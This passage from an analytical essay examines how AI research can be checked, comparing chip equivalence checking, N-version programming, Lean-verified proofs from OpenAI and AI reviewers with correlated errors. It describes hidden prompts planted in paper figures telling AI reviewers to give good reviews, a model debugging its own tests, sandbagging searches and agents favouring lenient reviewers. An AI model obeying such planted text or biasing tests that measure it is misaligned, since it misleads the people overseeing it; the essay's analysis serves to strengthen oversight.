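He and colleagues make the milder recommendation that companies should set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their targets for output, decide in advance which changes can merge without a human reader, and keep track of the code that people no longer examine. Combined with Danjou's sorting by risk, this gives a workable limit. The lab would cap changes that affect training, evaluation, monitoring or security at the number its reviewers can handle, and let other changes grow. If only one change in eight falls in the capped group,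 the existing reviewers can read all of those closely even at eight times the output.

This approach then depends on sorting the changes correctly, and a busy team will be tempted to call a change low-risk so that it can merge today. Somebody outside the team could audit the sorting by reading 100 randomly chosen low-risk changes each month. As with the training audits, even if that sample contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. At 800 changes a week, about 20 would miss the careful reading they needed.

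## Chip design: an industry where machines already check machine output

Chip companies have long worked with designs that no person could read. A modern processor has billions of transistors. Software decides how to connect most of them, and other software checks the result. The chip industry was therefore letting machines check machine output before AI labs were, and its experience gives some idea of when this works.

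### How software builds a chip and checks it

Engineers write a description of what the chip should do in a language that looks much like a programming language. A synthesis tool translates this into a network of logic gates, tiny circuits that each do something simple, such as switching on when both inputs are on. The tool also rearranges the gates to make the network smaller or faster, so the result may look nothing like the description. Other software then places the gates and routes the wires between them.

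The oldest check is simulation, in which software runs the design on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Simulation can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2^128 possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, so it can cover every input. Engineers state a property, for example that two parts of the chip never write to the same memory location at the same time, and software tries to prove that the design always satisfies it. Equivalence checking is a type of formal verification that tries to prove that two versions of a design give the same output for every input.

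Suppose an engineer writes that a burglar alarm should sound if the system is armed and the door is open, or if the system is armed and the window is open. A literal translation needs three gates, but the synthesis tool can do the same job with two: armed AND (door OR window). Now suppose a bug in the tool replaces the OR with a second AND.

| Armed | Door open | Window open | Description | Correct two-gate circuit | Faulty two-gate circuit |
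|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Yes | No | No | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Yes | Yes | No | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |
| Yes | No | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

An equivalence checker feeds the same inputs to both versions and adds a gate that switches on only if their outputs differ. It then searches for inputs that switch this gate on. It proves that none exist for the correct circuit and finds a counterexample for the faulty one, such as an armed system with only the door open. An engineer can confirm the counterexample by simulating that one case.

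With three inputs, the checker could try all eight combinations. On a real chip, it splits both versions into matching pieces and uses logic to rule out huge groups of inputs at once. Multiplication circuits are notoriously hard to check this way, and a checker sometimes runs out of time without an answer.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor calculated division results one digit at a time, using a lookup table to choose each digit. Some table entries were missing. Most divisions didn't need them, but dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.3337 instead of 1.3338. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions. By the formula for sampling training episodes, Intel would have had to test about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of finding it.

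Thomas Nicely discovered the Pentium's division bug in 1994 while searching for prime numbers, according to Hackaday's *A Die-Level Look At The Pentium FDIV Bug* (2024). His email about it soon reached a software company, which reproduced the error on its own Pentium. The company posted the email on an online forum, and within 24 hours ten more people had confirmed the bug (Abort Retry Fail, *Intel*). The failure had been silent, but once somebody knew which numbers to divide, any Pentium owner could check for it.

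Intel called the bug "an extremely minor technical problem" and at first restricted who could get a replacement. After weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million (Shirriff 2024, *Intel's $475 million error*).

Shirriff disagrees with Intel about the cause of the Pentium division bug. In 1994 Intel blamed an error in a script, which had left five entries out of the table. Shirriff examined the circuitry and concluded that 16 entries were missing because of a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, though only five of them could trigger the bug. The two mistakes need different checks. An equivalence check, which compares the intended table with the finished circuit, would have caught the error Intel described. It would have missed the one Shirriff described, because in Shirriff's account the intended table was itself wrong. Intel would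 then have needed a proof that the table gave correct answers to divisions.

Researchers had been developing such proofs for years before 1994, but the Pentium bug showed managers how expensive leaving them out could be. AMD brought in researchers who used a theorem prover to prove that the division routine of its K5 processor was correct. Intel made formal verification a regular part of its work on arithmetic circuits. It relied mainly on formal verification for the part of its 2008 Core i7 processor that executes instructions, and dropped much of the conventional testing for that part. The verification took about twenty person-years, so even a check done by software needed a lot of skilled labour to set up.

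### When machine checking keeps up

Equivalence checkers can keep up with synthesis tools, even though people stopped reading the gates long ago. Four conditions make this possible:

- **The specification is precise.** The engineer's description has an exact meaning, so there is a definite answer to whether a circuit matches it.
- **The checker uses a different method from the producer.** A synthesis tool looks for a smaller or faster arrangement of gates. The checker looks for an input on which two circuits disagree, and does not need to know why the tool chose its arrangement. A bug in one is unlikely to have a matching bug in the other.
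- **The answer is decisive.** The checker usually returns either a proof or a counterexample, and nobody has to weigh an opinion against a deadline.
- **A failure is visible and expensive.** A company cannot repair most faults in a finished chip with a software update. It has to change the design and manufacture the chip again, which can take months and cost millions of dollars.

The first three conditions determine whether a machine check works. The fourth affects whether a company pays for the check and acts on the result. Intel had strong technical reasons to prove its division table correct before 1994, but it became much more interested in formal methods after paying for the recall.

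### The cost of checking

Even with good tools, chip verification takes about half of project time, and most projects are late, according to a survey of 604 engineers and other industry staff published in 2026. Only 5% of those working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% two years earlier (Siemens EDA, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*).

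| Edition | Projects behind schedule | Right at first manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier surveys | About two-thirds | About 30% |
| 2022 | 66% | 24% |
| 2024 | 75% | 14% |
| 2026 | "Most" | 5% |

The 2022 figures come from Siemens EDA, and those for 2024 and earlier from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it benefits from evidence that verification is getting harder. It designs the survey and analyses the answers, while another company, Wilson Research Group, collects them. Siemens EDA's *Industry Data and Surveys* calls the survey "vendor-independent", and the company's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* says the 2024 sample left out Siemens's own customer list. But up to 2022, Siemens recruited some participants from members of its training site.

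The recruitment method changed in 2024, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing exact figures across that change. The fall from 24% to 14% may therefore partly reflect different participants. The fall from 14.4% to 5% is more reliable because both surveys recruited people in broadly the same way. With 320 chip participants, the margin of error on the 5% is about 2.4 points. However, the 2026 survey included more people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially hard to verify.

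A second manufacturing run doesn't always mean that checking failed, either. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four runs, Semiconductor Engineering reports, so they use the first chips as another test. Inexperience may also play a part, since the problem is worse among carmakers and other companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

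The survey doesn't establish why success has fallen. Siemens EDA suspects that more of the risk now comes from how hardware and software interact. Its *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail even when every block of the chip is correct and every formal property passes, because of an interaction that nobody had written down. Formal proofs miss such failures because they cover only the requirements in the specification.

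Workload is another possible reason. Matt Graham of Cadence, which also sells chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, without a matching increase in staff. Automation reduces the work each check takes, but companies seem to have used the freed capacity to design larger chips and more of them, so verification still takes up half the project. AI labs will probably also take on more work if AI makes their checks easier.

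Chip companies are now adding AI to verification. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey used some form of AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. Trust was one of the main obstacles. The leading uses include finding the causes of bugs and writing tests. An AI system that writes a useless test wastes some time, but it doesn't decide whether the circuit is correct.

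### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The second condition, a different method, is stricter than it sounds. In the 1970s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input.

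Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a small anti-missile program. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 conditions such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle.

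The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the screening would not remove shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a well-tested 28th program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be their individual failure rates. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). If P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails, the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this predicts about 127 shared failures in a million tests. There were actually 1,255, including two inputs on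 which eight programs failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

In a million tests, a program from a university in Virginia failed 323 times and one from a university in California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, both programs would be expected to fail on the same test about 0.3 times. But the California program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

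About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment.

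### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a careless version of the method. They objected that the programs were small, the programmers were students, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use.

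Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had an average failure rate of 0.07%, lower than in any of the critics' experiments with a published rate. The critics, like Knight and Leveson, had used students. They based their claim of few shared errors on counts of identical faults in the code, without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause shared failures if the same difficult inputs expose them.

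The best evidence in this exchange is a separate NASA experiment in which four universities developed 20 programs by a method much closer to the one the critics recommended. Its results also contradicted the assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but they clearly had the better argument on the narrow question of independence. It is less clear how far the result applies to large systems written by professionals.

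Researchers also disagreed about whether voting is still worthwhile when failures are correlated. *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* (Hatton, 1997) used the same data to argue that several average programs may be better than one good one. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated that a vote among three of the 27 programs would on average fail about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often.

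Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could count on such a gain. In the NASA data, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on test conditions. The benefit tended to shrink as the programs improved, whereas Hatton expected it to grow. Independence is also hard to confirm for the most critical software. Critical systems on an airliner should fail less than about once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that reliable.

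A second version can still be useful, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and a backup procedure took over. This requires less than voting does, because the system only has to detect a disagreement, not determine which program is right. It still misses any error that both programs make.

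The students had different backgrounds but solved the same problem in the same general way, by writing a program from the specification. An equivalence checker looks for a difference between two existing designs rather than designing the circuit again, so the parts that were hard for the designer need not be hard for the checker. Using a different company's AI model to repeat research is closer to hiring another student. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found 429 shared failures where independence predicted 115 when AI agents wrote the anti-missile program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting delivered less than half of the gain that independence would allow.

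### Which conditions does AI research lack?

AI research varies in how easily machines can check it, and some of it is nearly as easy to check as a circuit. For example, one AI agent might rewrite training code to make it faster, while another tests whether a new training method makes a model safer.

| Condition | Making training code faster | Making a model safer |
|---|---|---|
| Precise specification | Yes: the new code must give the same results as the old, within rounding error | No: researchers disagree about what to measure |
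| Different method | Yes: a program can run both versions and compare the numbers | Often not: a language model may judge another language model's answers |
| Decisive answer | Mostly: a mismatch proves a fault, but agreement on test inputs does not prove there is none | Rarely: the result is an estimate from a limited set of tests |
| Visible and expensive failure | Sometimes: a large error may ruin a training run, but a small one may go unnoticed | Often not: the model may do harm much later, or nobody may connect the harm to the method |

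The faster code meets the first two conditions well and the third fairly well. Mathematical proofs in Lean meet all three more fully. The safety experiment meets none of them reliably, and its most serious gap is the missing specification, because the other conditions partly depend on having one. Without a clear standard, an AI checker can only give an opinion, which a second checker can only agree or disagree with.

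A lab can improve verification by turning part of a vague question into a precise one. There is no exact test for whether a model is honest, but there is one for whether the reward code received the model's reasoning. OpenAI's detector can check every training run for this exposure, but researchers still need experiments and judgement to determine whether it changed a model's behaviour.

The exposed reasoning also shows why the fourth condition matters. Checking the input to a grader is much easier than proving that a processor divides correctly, yet Anthropic had no reliable way to do it. No customer could notice the mistake by doing a calculation, and nobody could demand a replacement model, so the lab had much less reason than a chipmaker to build the check before something went wrong.

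## AI research checked by AI

Mathematics is one of the few kinds of research in which a program can settle whether a result is correct. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, and included computer-checkable proofs for many of the results. Most research on AI models has no such proof, so labs often use another model to evaluate the work instead.

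### What a Lean proof guarantees

OpenAI used Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. Lean's core program checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step does not follow, so nobody has to trust the author. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, or assume something by adding an axiom, but a reader can easily search for both.

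However, Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the unsolved twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. An AI model might translate it as "for every number N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most two." This version doesn't require p and q to be different, which is easy to miss. Any prime above N can therefore serve as both, and Euclid proved over 2,000 years ago that such a prime always exists. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, but it wouldn't be a proof of the twin prime conjecture.

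Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in a 249-page document. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that checking their translation into formal language meant reading only twelve formal statements.

The model that found those ten arguments also wrote the Lean versions, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This does not weaken the proofs, because Lean's core program checks them independently of the model. It could weaken the translation, though, because a model that misunderstood a problem while solving it might well misunderstand it the same way while translating it.

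A Lean proof also doesn't establish that the written proof beside it is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) includes an exchange in which a user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a faulty proof that repeated the wrong root, and asked for that argument in Lean. Astra returned a valid proof with the correct roots, so a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

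Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Even so, a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper cannot rely on Lean's check of the whole theorem.

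| Claim | Does an accepted Lean proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| The formal statement follows from the axioms | Yes |
| The formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper | No, somebody has to compare them |
| The written proof is correct | No, the Lean proof may use a different argument |
| The result is new | No, somebody has to know the earlier work |

The last row became a problem in August, when experts complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported.

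Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. This result covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so a mathematician comparing twelve statements with twelve theorems has a much easier job. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a lab could ever fully automate the comparison.

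### What happened to the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI grouped the October manuscripts into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no Lean proof. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the work. The group had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

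The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and updating a citation in one.

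Reports conflict about who caught the error. Infobae, relying on Scientific American, credits outside experts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. If the second account is right, OpenAI had a check that could find the error but published before completing that check.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. By early October, mathematicians had not confirmed the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems.

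Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model attempted roughly 4,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If it could not solve 3,600 of them but wrote a convincing wrong proof for 1% of those, it would have produced 36 false results, about a tenth of the 372 families. A low error rate per attempt can therefore become a high error rate among published results. Lean proofs avoid this problem because Lean rejects a wrong proof however many attempts the model makes.

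When a proof hasn't been checked in Lean, mathematicians have to read the paper, and some papers are nearly unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". This opinion is not much use without the expert audit that the model also recommended, because the model may have spotted a real mistake or failed to follow a correct argument.

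GPT-6 Astra gave Bastounis and colleagues a more useful answer when they asked about the Navier–Stokes proof. In under four minutes, it identified the page of the paper and the lines of Lean code that disagreed. They had already told it which step they suspected, so the exchange does not show that Astra would have found the mismatch alone. But anybody can compare the two formulas, so it matters little that OpenAI built both the model that wrote the proof and the one that criticised it.

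OpenAI handled two of its next results in different ways. On 26 October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm must be on certain problems. Three specialists, two of whom had helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to check it. At their request, OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version immediately, Inc. Russia reported.

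It also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is logically sound. It withheld this 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. They may check it very carefully, but nobody else can look for mistakes until they release it.

### Research with no proof to check

Most AI research ends in an argument based on experiments, and no program can simply accept or reject such an argument. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of research alone. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given an unfamiliar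 kind of data.

Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the answers better than most reviewers.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most of the technical problems themselves, though people had to fix a bug in the agent software. The research was much worse. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

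Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, but they often did so after a single small experiment. A monitor designed to detect cheating would not have caught this failure.

Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model, which saw nothing else. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, these copies never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. So a model can recognise some of the faults in work by another copy of itself. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again with better data, partly because the reviews listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones.

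The agents also consulted three outside AI reviewing tools. The most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Investment banks shopped for lenient credit ratings to get a better price for their bonds, but the agents had no fee at stake. Letting a producer choose which of several opinions to rely on can be enough to weaken a check.

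These rejections do not prove that AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. To find out, researchers would have to give the same reviewers good papers too, such as the original authors' own.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The human graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test them.

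Human review is not a very reliable standard either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI reviewer could therefore match ordinary conference review and still be a poor basis for deciding how to train a model.

Other projects give agents research tasks that can be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project by Wen and colleagues in which agents tried to improve how a stronger model learns from a weaker model's judgements. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. Wen and colleagues scored the agents by how well the stronger model performed after training, and reported that the agents did better than a limited human baseline.

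A score like this is easy to compute and hard to dispute. But it usually depends on researchers knowing the answers to the test questions, and the method is ultimately meant for questions whose answers they would not know. Success on the first kind of question is only indirect evidence of success on the second.

Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading labs is open-ended and how much consists of raising a known score. This uncertainty matters for the whole analogy. If a good score exists for most of the work, machine checks could cover most AI research fairly soon. If the important decisions are mostly open-ended, labs will rely on judgement where mistakes do the most damage.

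### Models that help to test themselves

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. The model's system card describes the risk that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could influence the tools that measure it.

There was a practical case for having the model repair the tests. A lab with broken tests and a release date has to repair them quickly, release the model with fewer results, or delay. If the model can repair the tests in an afternoon, the lab is less likely to drop them.

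Even a model with no bad intentions can leave a test biased. Suppose a test of dangerous skills has two bugs, one that crashes the program and another that marks some correct answers as wrong. The staff will ask the model to fix the crash because they can't continue until it's fixed. The second bug makes the model look less dangerous than it is, but the staff may not suspect a bug when they see a low score.

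Hurried debugging tends to remove bugs that produce inconvenient results and leave those that produce reassuring ones. A human programmer could make the same mistake. Whether an AI or a human repaired the test, the lab should run it on an older model whose skills it already knows and check that the score matches them.

Labs have safeguards for AI graders. In Anthropic's search for sandbagging, for example, a researcher read the transcripts that a Claude grader had flagged. This check catches the grader's false alarms but not its misses, because the researcher never sees the transcripts it wrongly passed. Also reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would give the lab some evidence of what the grader misses.

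Hiring an outside organisation does not necessarily solve the problem. The METR and Redwood team that investigated the Hugging Face breach did not work for OpenAI, but it relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts. Depending on a producer's tools is a different weakness from depending on its money, and it needs a different remedy.

An author can also manipulate an AI reviewer directly. Nick Brown, who was searching papers for hidden prompts, found one in a figure in a preprint, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The prompt, in tiny text the same colour as the graph, instructed AI reviewers to give the paper a good review. The publisher of a biomechanics paper that also contained a hidden prompt has retracted it. If one copy of a model obeys such an instruction, other copies probably will too, so sending the paper to five of them adds little protection.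 A person reading the figure would probably not notice the text, but would not be influenced by it either.

### How much a second model adds

A second checker is useful mainly for catching faults that the first one missed. If the first checker misses a share m of all faults, and the second misses a share c of those, then a share m × c of all faults gets past both. For example, if each checker misses 10% of all faults, but the second misses 60% of those the first missed, 6% of all faults get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

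| Second checker | Faults it misses overall | Faults it misses among those the first missed | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Less accurate, independent | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Equally accurate, with similar blind spots | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Makes exactly the same errors | 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the third case, adding more copies of the same model might barely help. If the overlap comes from a fixed group of faults that no copy can recognise, and each copy misses the other faults at random, that group must make up about 5.8% of all faults.

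There is good evidence that language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The table uses a different measure, which is how often the second checker fails when the first has failed. But the 60% figure still suggests that agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right than a lab might assume.

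Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. It also found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

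Most of this evidence comes from short questions and from models that companies have since replaced. The 2026 experiments that repeated Knight and Leveson's missile problem with AI agents are closer to real work, and they also produced far more shared failures than would be expected if the failures were independent. Neither kind of study measures how often two current models overlook the same flaw in a research argument, which is the figure a lab would need.

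A lab could measure this on its own work by planting known faults. Suppose it plants 200 and the first model misses 20. If the second model also misses 10% of the faults, independently of the first, it should miss about two of those 20. If it misses 12, the overlap is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. The interval is wide, but it is far enough above 10% to reject independence.

### Does cheap checking stop erosion?

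AI has made formal proof faster. *Formalization of Erdős problems* reports that Thomas Bloom and Bhavik Mehta took from January to July 2022 to formalise Bloom's solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with Bloom learning Lean as he went. OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17, only 16% of the total, writing and checking the Lean version, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The proofs are very different, so the comparison is rough.

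AI therefore does make precisely stated research easier to check, which weakens the first link in the chain of erosion. Yet OpenAI published more than half of its main results in October without a Lean proof. It was open about this and plans to add more formal proofs, and mathematicians often circulate papers before anyone has reviewed them. But OpenAI did not wait for a check that it already knew how to do, and mathematicians now have to do much of the work. If an expert needed two weeks to check each of the 216 unformalised main results, checking them all would take one person more than eight years. By comparison, OpenAI estimated that using the model to find all ten of its August results would cost about $2,000.

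Academic references are another case where easy checks have not been enough. Anyone can find out in a few minutes whether a cited paper exists. Yet Retraction Watch reported that an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers in the medical index PubMed found that one in 277 papers published in early 2026 cited at least one nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. AI probably caused much of the problem, but it also made the problem practical to measure, because the auditors used it to separate invented references from badly formatted ones. Journals could run the same check on every submission, but someone has to make it a condition of publication.

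Cheap checking can also make verification worse while the lab's records improve. Suppose a model misses 10% of faults and a human reviewer independently misses 30%, so 3% get past both. The lab then replaces the human with a second model that misses only 10% overall but misses 60% of the faults that the first model misses. The share of faults that get through doubles to 6%, even though the lab's records show faster, cheaper reviews, a more accurate second reviewer and two checks on every item.

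Nobody in this example skips a check or lowers a written standard, and a manager judging only by speed, cost and accuracy would approve the change. NASA's safety staff and Boeing's representatives lost their independence because of who paid and supervised them. An AI lab could protect its reviewers from both pressures and still lose independence by choosing two similar models.

Labs that follow the historical advice to separate the checker from the producer need to separate them technically as well as organisationally. A different company's model may help, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that it will help less than one would expect from the change of company. A different method is usually better: a program that compares two outputs, a test on a model with known behaviour, or a person who works through the evidence before seeing any model's opinion. Where none of these is available,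 the lab should at least record which model checked the work and how much the errors it misses overlap with those the producer misses.

OpenAI's August results carried the review status "agent-reviewed", according to noze. The label is honest, but readers can't tell from it whether the reviewing agent ran on the same model as the author. A lab could publish that information alongside the overlap from its planted faults. Ideally, outsiders would write those faults without help from either model, because a model asked to invent them may leave out the kinds it cannot detect.
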